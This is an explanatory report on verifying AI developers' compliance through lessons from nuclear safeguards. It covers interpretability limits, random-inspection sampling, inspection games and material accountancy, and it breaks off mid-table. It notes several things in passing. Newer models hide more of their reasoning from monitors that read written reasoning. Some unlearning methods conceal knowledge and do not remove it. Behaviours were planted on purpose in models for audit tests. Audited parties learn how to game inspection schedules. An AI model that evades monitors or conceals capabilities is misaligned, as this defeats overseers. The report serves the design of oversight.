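# Verifying AI developers whose models cannot be explained: what nuclear safeguards offer

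## What would it mean to inspect a model nobody can explain?

Verification means finding out whether a party follows a rule or keeps an agreement. In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), that party is usually a developer, a company that builds large AI systems, and the rule may come from a law, a treaty or the company's own published policy. An inspector is anyone outside the developer who checks its claims, whether a public body or a private auditor.

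Few fields have as long a record of such checking as nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, carried out its first inspection in the field in 1962. It now checks across most of the world that states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, and it calls these checks safeguards. Its inspectors can reach conclusions without watching everything a state does, which is why people who want to hold AI developers to their promises keep returning to the nuclear example. The comparison is obviously weak in one respect, because the developer of an advanced AI model cannot fully explain it, whereas physicists know what plutonium is and what it can do.

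### Models, weights and opacity

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next word of an answer. It contains adjustable values, often billions of them, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model. A program runs examples through it, measures the error in its predictions (the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model.

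An opaque model is one whose behaviour nobody, including its developer, can fully explain or predict from its internals. A model can be opaque without being secret. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, record all of its internal activity, switch parts of it off and run it again, and still be unable to say why it gave one answer and not another. Researchers know exactly what arithmetic the model performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the model's behaviour. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has written that outsiders are right to be concerned about this lack of understanding, which he called "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

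### How far explanation reaches in late 2026

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. Most of the recent argument concerns neurons, the small computing units that make up much of a language model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a neuron computes one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that activation and adds the result to the running state that later layers work on. If researchers could say in a sentence what each neuron responds to and what it adds, the model would start to look like a machine with labelled parts.

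For years most of the field thought this was hopeless. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such cases by superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. On that view, researchers have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and then study that model instead.

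Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that the field misread its own evidence. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to establish the older view. When he went back to the image model, he concluded that flaws in its architecture had made the late layers look incoherent. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where researchers had at first found almost none. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. A project he had started at OpenAI, published in 2023, found about 1.7%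 of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, but the two projects used different models and tools, so their figures are not directly comparable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for "one thing".

Other work has similar findings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples is a neuron that adds the word "John" when a prompt concerns either John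 the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or John the Evangelist. The inputs have nothing in common, and an automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name, but its contribution is clear. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to that fact.

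The objections concern the step from understanding a model's parts to understanding the whole. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. In the same account, Cammarata says he does not have a full solution and leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

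A pseudonymous team has quantified part of this worry. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. That limit comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The results across 23 open models were awkward for both camps. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons. This suggests that a complete explanation of a single token from the largest model would have to combine about 286,000 contributions, even if each were understandable alone. The test does not address the 90% estimate, which the team plans to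 examine separately.

All of this work used models with public weights. testingthewaters (2026) points out in the LessWrong forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some will.

Full explanation has meanwhile become a lower priority inside those companies. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. A year later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety uses within 6 to 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing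 it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who rely on a model's written reasoning to catch misconduct may catch less of it.

The practical benefit so far is that this work helps auditors search a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in open models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An inspector in late 2026 can therefore get readable labels for many parts of a model, at least if the model is open. No one yet knows how to use these labels to predict reliably what the whole model will do in an untested situation.

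### Resources, process and behaviour

Much of what an inspector might want to know requires no such forecast. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement that requires an independent safety auditor to approve any training run with certain high-risk characteristics in advance. One might be the use of more than a set amount of compute, the computing work in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An inspector enforcing that threshold has to check resources, namely how many chips the developer has and what they were doing. An inspector enforcing the approval requirement has to check a process, namely whether the auditor signed before training began and whether the developer then trained the model as described. Baker also describes a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain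 level, which would require the inspector to judge the behaviour of the model itself.

Opacity hardly affects a count of chips, but it does affect checks on process, because records can prove that a developer took a required step without proving that the step worked. For example, developers use "unlearning" to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and an inspector could in principle confirm from logs that a company had applied it. But when Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity material, most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A company that applied such a method might declare in good faith, but wrongly, that its model no longer has the knowledge.

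That company has not lied, and an inspector needs to distinguish it from a developer that knows about a dangerous capability and conceals it. To check for concealment, the inspector can compare the declaration with internal test results, interview staff, and look for inconsistent records, because someone at the company has recorded or remembers the truth. If the developer does not know, no such evidence exists. The inspector would have to learn something new about the model, usually by testing it, and might do better to ask how the developer tried to find out than to ask for a flat assurance. Penalties for false statements also do little in this case, and might backfire if a company decided that it was safer not to look.

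The two cases can also overlap, as when a developer runs a few tests, dislikes the trend and stops. Whether that counts as hiding or as ignorance depends on what the rule required the developer to find out, so a rule for opaque models must require developers to investigate as well as report.

### How safeguards work

IAEA safeguards begin with a declaration, in which the inspected party states what it has and does. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and reports what material it holds and where. Inspectors then test the report for correctness (whether what the state declared is true) and completeness (whether it left anything out).

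Inspectors verify declared material mainly through accountancy, comparing the records with their own measurements, supported by seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design. It is harder to verify that a state has declared everything. The early system concentrated on declared sites, and the IAEA began strengthening its ability to find undeclared ones only after Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) now lists three objectives for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements: detecting diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

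The agency seeks to give "credible assurances" rather than certainty. Its most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. It draws this conclusion when a full evaluation has found no indication to the contrary. The conclusion is therefore only as reliable as the inspectors' ability to recognise such an indication, and nuclear inspectors are better able to do so than inspectors of opaque models would be.

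The agency uses a few figures to decide how hard to look. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Detection time is an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, measured, for instance, from the removal of the material to the end of the path to a weapon. The agency uses it to plan how often inspectors should visit. The related conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it already had all the necessary plants and had tested its processes.

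| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Both ideas need adjusting for AI. The physics of the bomb keeps the 8 kg figure roughly constant, but better algorithms may, as Baker notes, reduce the computation that high-risk development requires, and rule-makers would then have to lower the compute threshold. A finished model also needs no conversion, so the developer can run it as soon as training ends. If a rule forbids building a certain model, most of the useful time for detecting a violation is therefore before training ends.

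Detection probability is the chance that inspectors find a violation. The IAEA sets targets in these terms, for example a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. For opaque models it helps to split the figure into two factors:

detection probability = selection probability × identification probability

Selection probability is the chance that an inspection looks at an item or a moment where the violation can be seen. It depends mainly on how many checks the inspectors make and how they choose them. Identification probability is the chance that an inspector who is looking at the right item recognises the violation. Suppose inspections reach the right training run nine times out of ten, but inspectors recognise the violation in only one in five of those cases. The detection probability is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Checking every run would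 raise it to only 20%.

Nuclear inspectors have trouble with identification too. A state may replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrow material from another plant during a visit, or falsify its records, and the agency plans for all of these. But dummy fuel differs from real fuel in physical ways that are known in advance, and the right instrument will detect them. With an opaque model, the inspector may have the weights, logs and outputs and still not know which feature of them would be a violation.

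The opposite error is a false alarm, in which inspectors report a violation that did not occur. Inspectors who treat every oddity as suspect will miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. Opaque models produce plenty of oddities, many of them harmless, so inspectors who judge a model by its behaviour have to decide in advance how much evidence an accusation needs.

### Checks inside a state and between states

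"Nuclear verification" covers at least two practices, and writers on AI often conflate them. Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, call the IAEA's work *intra*-state verification in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026). Its purpose is to establish that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, and to give timely warning if someone diverts a significant quantity of material. Arms control verification is *inter*-state. Two or more governments agree on a limit, ideally in a binding treaty, and each then judges from what it observes whether the others are keeping to it.

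Arms control agreements have no standard method of verification. Under some, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, and presumably spies, to count each other's weapons. Under others, they also declared the numbers, types and locations of their weapons and let in each other's inspectors. Panda and McKeon cite the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) as an extremely intrusive case. The monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, by contrast, works entirely from a distance, through a network of some 300 stations that pick up the waves and airborne particles from an explosion.

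For AI, the choice of precedent changes who inspects whom. A national authority or auditor that examines a company does work closer to the IAEA's, with the company in place of the state. A pact between rival governments to limit training would need something closer to arms control, and each government would have to answer for firms it may not fully control. The two kinds of inspection can be combined, since a government would have to know what its own companies were doing before it could reassure a rival about them. But they require different powers, and a tool that suits one may be useless for the other.

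### Matching the tools one by one

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools individually, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" concern the institution as a whole. It covers 24 tools that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards uses to evaluate states, grouped by whether the information comes from the state itself, the agency's own field activities, or other sources such as the press. For each tool, Krawec looked for a counterpart in model development and compute, then assessed its feasibility based on its technical complexity, whether it needed cooperation between states, who would be willing and able to adopt it, and whether adoption could happen within about a year or would take far longer.

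Krawec discusses three of the tools at length, and they received three different ratings.

The Open Source Information System, an internal IAEA database, rates high. It uses keywords to gather material such as news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, adds new entries twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts confirm or discard each entry by hand. An AI version could collect model releases, patents, leaks and data on chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent, though Krawec concedes that its coverage would be incomplete.

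The Voluntary Reporting Scheme rates medium. Under it, states send the agency trade data and other information that they have no legal duty to provide. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and evaluations, and they could add incident reports, summaries of compute use or detailed results of adversarial testing. A voluntary scheme depends on developers' willingness to report, which the threat of legislation might increase.

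The Physical Inventory Listing rates low. In nuclear safeguards, it is a complete itemised list of the material at a facility, which the agency uses in its material balance. The AI counterpart would be a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, including memory and cooling. Krawec finds the idea sound but sees no body with the power to demand such a list.

These ratings are one author's judgements, and for the three tools they reflect institutional obstacles much more than technical ones. A tool looks more feasible the less it needs from the developer. That ordering is a concern because the IAEA treats open sources as a supplement. According to Krawec, the agency's system works because analysts compare the three streams of information with one another. A public database of AI news would have little to corroborate as long as no one can require the declarations or carry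 out the inspections. The hardware list and the news database cover a developer's resources and activities. Voluntary reports can describe a model's behaviour, but only as far as the developer has understood it.

### Is the nuclear comparison sound?

Baker gives the most developed argument in favour. Baker reviewed how states have verified nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on nuclear tests, and asked whether verifying AI treaties would be harder. Baker concludes that "with certain preparations" the foreseeable challenges would become manageable. A challenge is manageable in this sense if it is no greater than one faced by a nuclear verification system that states adopted and that succeeded.

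Baker responds to three likely objections to inspections. Developers and governments will worry about their secrets, but nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the two superpowers exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Inspections also cost money and interrupt work, but Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost for large data centres would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear facilities. The lack of precedent is not decisive either, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one, as when safeguards covered research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. Baker still envisages substantial preparation. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what runs on them, and governments would have to set up an initial, incomplete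 system that they could extend quickly once there was political will.

The historical record behind this is good but limited. The strongest system in each of the three groups has had no known major failure, and it detected the few known attempts at serious violation. Weaker predecessors failed, especially the early safeguards that covered only declared sites. There have been too few attempts to establish a detection rate, and the record would not include violations that nobody discovered.

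Krawec reports that critics often dismiss an IAEA for AI as unworkable because the technology is different, enforcement would be harder, or states play a different role in it. Ankit Panda and Chris LaRoche wrote a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the problems with the AI–nuclear analogy. In a companion piece, Panda and McKeon also call the analogy "troubled", but they think it offers useful guidance on verification, among other areas. They warn the technical community that the main obstacles to robust nuclear verification have been political, both at home and abroad, and that the same will probably be true of AI. In a 2023 study, Baker had already described states as less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security ranked low among their priorities, and expected that to change only as the risks became more pressing.

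The two sides are therefore closer on verification than their verdicts on the analogy suggest. For opaque models, the larger gap is in the scope of Baker's argument, which covers training on industrial quantities of specialised chips, verified through mechanisms built onto those chips. That scope includes resources and much of the process, but the rule about offensive cyber capabilities fits less well. Hardware inspection might establish that the developer ran the agreed benchmark, on which weights and on what date, but not that a model with a low score lacks the capability. Nuclear inspectors gained no experience with that problem from counting warheads or weighing plutonium.

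## How many random checks are enough?

Inspectors who cannot examine everything can check a random sample instead. The sample size they need depends on the size of the violation they want to find and the risk they will accept of missing it. The IAEA has a formula for calculating the sample size, and it works for chips as well as for drums of uranium.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a developer declares N items, such as chips, and has secretly falsified D of them. An inspector picks n items at random and checks them. Any one falsified item escapes if it is among those the inspector leaves alone, which happens with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all D escape is therefore roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Call the largest such chance the inspector will accept β. An inspector who sets the two equal and solves for n arrives at the formula in the IAEA's glossary, which rounds the result up to a whole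 number:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The result is approximate because falsified items do not escape checking quite independently of one another. Each one that escapes takes up an unchecked place and leaves slightly fewer for the rest, so the true chance of missing them all is a little below β, which puts the error on the safe side.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, some of them misused, and an inspector accepts a 5% chance of finding none of the misused ones (β = 0.05). Assume for now that checking a misused chip always reveals the misuse.

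| Misused chips out of 100,000 | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 25,887 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

If the developer misuses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who checks 300 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. For the same chance of finding a single misused chip, the inspector has to check 95,000. The share of chips misused matters far more than the total number of chips, so 300 checks would also be enough if the developer misused 10,000 out of a million. Random checking therefore takes little effort to find widespread misuse but is almost useless for finding a single misused chip.

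Nuclear inspectors can find D partly from physics, by dividing the amount of material that worries them by the average amount in each item. If a store holds 1,000 containers with 0.4 kg of plutonium in each, anyone who wants a significant quantity, 8 kg, has to empty at least 20 of them. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%, which in this store would take 12, 35 or 109 checks.

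A limit on compute has a similar property, because a large training run needs many chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many inspections it would take to find a secret run whose chips are split into groups of 16 at separate sites. For a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years, inspectors would need to make 24,112 visits a year if the run used 10^25 FLOP, but only 267 if it used 10^27, because the bigger run has to occupy more sites. For comparison, the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 places.

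Rules about a particular model have no such minimum. One forbidden set of weights or one skipped safety review is enough for a violation. D is then 1, and the inspector needs some reason to look in the right place. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets customers verify, block by block, the records of how a company fine-tuned (further trained) and ran a model. If the company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a customer who verifies ten at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If it tampers with only one block, the chance is 1%. The paper therefore suggests also aiming checks at the few blocks that matter most for a particular threat, which works if the customer has guessed the threat correctly.

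*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a verification system detects violations about as often as its weakest part does, because a rational violator will guess which part that is and exploit it. An inspector who already checks 300 chips at one data centre may therefore gain more from a first visit to another data centre than from checking 300 more chips at the same one.

### Looking without recognising

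So far the inspector has recognised every misused chip. Let q be the identification probability for a misused chip. Each misused chip now escapes with probability 1 − q × n/N, and the number of checks becomes

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)) / q

If the inspector recognises only half the violations they look at, finding one of the 1,000 misused chips takes about 600 checks instead of 300. If only one chip is misused, the formula gives 190,000 checks, which is more than the number of chips. An inspector who checked every chip once would find the misused one only half the time. An inspector who cannot recognise violations will find none, however many chips they check.

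The IAEA's basic formula leaves q out because it treats measurement error as negligible. Where the error is too large to ignore, inspectors divide the sample among several methods. A quick measurement will show that a container is nearly empty, but only a more precise one will show that a small fraction is missing. A thief can exploit this by taking a little from many containers. That raises D, so inspectors are more likely to pick a falsified container but less likely to notice anything wrong with it. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with a developer that used all its chips for forbidden work 1% of the time.

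Some checks have a q close to 1. A seal either shows signs of tampering or it doesn't, and the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a similarly simple check for chips sold abroad. The US export-control agency would keep a register of chip owners, draw serial numbers at random and require the owners to send in those chips at short notice. It could lend them spares while it held the chips. A missing chip would trigger further investigation or an on-site inspection. The sampling formula fits this scheme almost unchanged, but a chip that arrives on time is evidence only of where it was, not of what it had been computing.

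Visits to hidden sites are less reliable. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* also gives figures for inspectors who find the chips on only half of their visits to the right site. For the smaller run in groups of 16 chips, the number of inspections needed each year doubles to 48,224, compared with the roughly 30,000 made by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. If the same run is split into groups of 2,048 chips, the number more than quadruples, from 329 to 1,525, because there are so few sites to find that inspectors have to repeat their rounds.

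Repeating an inspection is useful only if the inspector might find on the second visit what they missed on the first. The formula with q assumes this, because it treats each miss as independent. That assumption is doubtful for opaque models. An inspector whose test misses a forbidden capability in one copy of a model will probably miss it in the next, since the copies are identical. If there is a 50% chance that the test can reveal the capability at all, the detection probability cannot rise above 50%, however many copies the inspector tests. Once the detection probability is close to that limit, money is better spent on improving the test than on checking more copies, though behavioural testing has limits of its own.

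### Choosing the moment

The same arithmetic works for time, with months in place of chips. If inspectors make surprise visits in three randomly chosen months of the year, they have a 3/12, or 25%, chance of catching a violation that is visible for one month. If it is visible for two months, all three visits miss it with probability (10 × 9 × 8)/(12 × 11 × 10), or about 55%, so the chance of catching it is about 45%. If it is visible for six months, that chance rises to about 91%.

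How long the evidence lasts can therefore matter as much as how often inspectors come. In *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) judge inspection schedules by the probability that inspectors detect the misuse of a plant before its signs disappear. By this standard, a training run that fills a data centre for three months is fairly easy to detect. But a developer that runs a forbidden model for an afternoon may leave no evidence for an inspector who arrives the following week, unless someone has kept a record.

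The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. Its standard agreements also let it make some routine inspections unannounced. A short-notice random inspection takes place on a randomly chosen date, with less warning than usual. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, trace the idea to the early 1980s, when the number of plants under safeguards was growing without an increase in the inspection budget.

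Surprise inspections are of little use if the operator can change its records while the inspectors are on their way. To prevent this, the agency uses a "mailbox", a secure record into which the operator enters its data before knowing whether an inspection will follow. The operator then keeps the declared items on site for an agreed period so that any inspectors who come can compare them with the entries. In a 1993 trial at a Westinghouse fuel plant in the United States, the operator sent its declarations by fax and also stored them in a tamper-indicating computer. Inspectors came eight times in about six months. Sanborn and Lu judge the trial largely successful, although a small percentage of items passed through the plant too quickly for anyone to check them. In an earlier trial without a mailbox, at a General Electric plant, the agency could not meet its goal of verifying all the material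 going in and out.

Random inspection also brought practical problems. Experts at a 1991 IAEA meeting worried about keeping the plans confidential, about inspectors' morale, and about what the agency should report on a plant that had never been selected for inspection.

Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, worked out how many visits a uranium enrichment plant would need. In their example the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20% and uses the difference to make undeclared low enriched uranium. It needs 19 days to make a significant quantity. The operator knows when the annual stocktaking will happen and stops for those 14 days, which leaves 351 days to choose from. With r random visits the detection probability is

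1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Thirteen visits raise the probability of detection to just over 50%, the agency's goal for this material. By the same formula, 95% would take 54 visits. Inspectors at the time were already visiting such plants up to 17 to 21 times a year, more than the 50% goal required, but they had no means of detecting this violation, so the identification probability was zero.

More visits do shorten the time the operator must hold each cylinder. In the companion calculations for checking declared material, the operator had to hold each one for 32 days with six visits a year, and 18 visits cut this to 11. Boyer and colleagues thought that both sides could accept 10 to 14. An AI developer could use a mailbox too, by submitting a daily record of its training jobs that it could not later alter and keeping intermediate copies of each model for a set time. Storing those copies would be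 easier than holding uranium cylinders.

### When the inspected party watches the inspector

These calculations assume the violator learns nothing during the year, but a plant operator sees inspectors come and go and can plan around them. Mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, which model a contest between an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may break the rules.

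Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, considers a plant where a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, and one earlier visit may find it sooner. A violator wants as much time as possible between the start of the violation and its discovery. If there are no false alarms, the inspector never misses a violation, and the operator can see the early visit, the inspector should make that visit in the middle of the year. A violation then lasts six months whether it starts at the beginning of January or right after the visit, and making the date unpredictable would not improve on this.

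If the operator cannot tell whether the visit has already happened, then under Avenhaus's formulas the inspector instead draws the date at random from roughly the first 63% of the year. The expected time to discovery falls from 6 months to about 4.4 months.

A fixed and publicly known number of visits creates a worse problem. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) compares a fixed number of visits with an expected number when the operator sees every visit, and finds that the fixed number has no deterrent effect. In the example of three random months, the operator knows after the third visit that no more will come until January, which leaves at least one safe month in three years out of four. Inspectors can close this gap by deciding separately each month, with a one-in-four chance of a visit. They still make three visits a year on average, but a one-month violation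 now runs a 25% risk of a visit whenever it takes place. The drawbacks are an uneven workload and about one year in thirty with no visit at all.

In another comparison, Krieger and Avenhaus found that when an operator adapts as the year goes on, inspectors who fix all their dates in January can expect to detect a violation just as quickly as those who choose each date after the previous visit. Inspectors can therefore use whichever method is easier to organise.

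*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) draws two distinctions that help apply these results to AI. The first is between site visits, which the inspected party can observe, and remote surveillance, which it may not be able to observe. An inspector who holds copies of a developer's logs could examine a random selection without the developer knowing which, and so keep the advantage that site visits lose. The second is between games in which every day of delay counts and games in which inspectors succeed only if they detect the violation before a deadline. The six-month result belongs to the first kind. A ban on training a certain model is closer to the second, with the end of the training run as the deadline, so a visit in the middle of the year may come too late.

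### Five audit schedules compared

Companies that report on their AI systems year after year can learn an auditor's habits in much the same way. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, built a simulator to test different audit schedules. In each of twelve rounds, a company reports a fairness score between 0 and 1 and the number of cases it covers. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true score and flags any gap between the two scores that is too large to be chance. For a score of 0.5, the permitted gap is about 0.03 with 1,000 cases and 0.10 with 100.

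They tested five schedules against a company that overstated its score by 0.05. The delays below are averages over 30 runs, counting the first round as round 0.

| Schedule | Detection with 1,000 cases | Detection with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | Round 5.0 | Never |
| Every third round | Round 2.0 | Never |
| Four random rounds, known to the company | Round 1.3 | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum of 500 cases | Round 2.0 | Round 2.0 |
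| Every fourth round, then every round once a gap appears | Round 4.0 | Never |

The minimum sample closed the gap left by thin data by flagging any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. It would also flag an honest company with few cases to report. The schedule that increased audits after a suspicious result addressed a different gap, the rounds that nobody audits. It took longer to find the overstatement than auditing every third round, but it halved the harm in unaudited rounds. Burnat and Davidson measure this harm as the size of the misstatement multiplied by the number of people in the report.

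Neither remedy closed both gaps. When the company used its advance knowledge of the audit dates, all five schedules failed, including the one with random dates. Burnat and Davidson expect that if the dates were drawn privately, the company could no longer be certain of escape, but they did not simulate this. Their simulated companies also follow fixed scripts rather than search for the best response, so a real company might do better against any of these schedules.

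Every audit in the simulation reveals the true score, but an inspector of an opaque model would not have that advantage. The comparison covers only how to select what to audit, and does not address the harder part of the detection probability, which is the chance that an audit finds a problem in an item that has one.

### Three inspections or seven

A formula can convert a number of inspections into a chance of detection, but somebody still has to decide what chance is high enough. Governments were arguing over that decision when inspection games were new. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, the first published inspection game was probably Melvin Dresher's, from 1962. Dresher suggested using it for a nuclear test ban.

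Early the next year the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating such a ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to go and look, but a foreign inspector might also spy.

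Suppose seismographs recorded 50 ambiguous tremors in a year and five were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random, and always recognised a test site when they saw one, would catch at least one test 28% of the time with three visits and 55% of the time with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by visiting the most suspicious tremors first. No seismologist could have said whether 28% was too low or 55% was enough, because that depends partly on what a secret test is worth to the side that carries it out and what that side would lose if caught.

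Daley reads each figure as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Besides the gap between three and seven, disagreements about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty were obstacles to a comprehensive ban, and the two sides never agreed on one. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required the inspections.

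## Can computing power be accounted for like plutonium?

Random checks can miss a thief who takes a little from many containers. Nuclear inspectors look for such losses with material accountancy, which means checking that the amounts received, shipped out and still on hand add up. Several proposals for limiting AI training apply the same idea to compute.

### The material balance

The IAEA divides a plant into areas in which the operator can measure everything that crosses the boundary. The operator records each increase (a delivery, or plutonium newly made in a reactor) and each decrease (a shipment, measured waste, radioactive decay). Periodically, often once a year, it also takes stock of what is physically there. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the books and the stock:

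MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. The books then show 600 kg. If the operator finds 597 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. If it finds 602 kg, the MUF is −2 kg, an apparent gain.

In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, because staff only have to count the assemblies. A plant that handles powder or solution almost never gets zero, because scales and chemical tests have errors and some material sticks to pipes, filters and the insides of glove boxes. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had built up as residue in the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. The operator took about two years to recover most of it.

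Inspectors therefore need to know how large a MUF measurement error alone could produce. They combine the uncertainties of all the measurements into one standard deviation, written σMUF. Random errors partly cancel out over many measurements, but systematic ones do not, since a scale that reads 0.5% light does so every time. The inspectors then set a limit, traditionally two or three standard deviations either side of zero, and investigate any MUF outside it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that has lost nothing will cross the two-sigma limit about once in 22 balances and the three-sigma limit about once in 370. The wider limit causes fewer false alarms, but it also lets a thief take more material before the MUF crosses it.

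### How much plutonium the error can hide

In the 1970s, experience at working plants produced figures for how accurately each type of plant should be able to close its balance. The expected standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. In a large reprocessing plant, an error of 1% is a lot of plutonium.

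Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, which would yield about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The plant is still unfinished after repeated postponements, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). At full output, 1% of a year's plutonium would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, and a three-sigma alarm would sound only at 240 kg. The table gives the chance that one annual balance would set off this alarm, counting only apparent losses.

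| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
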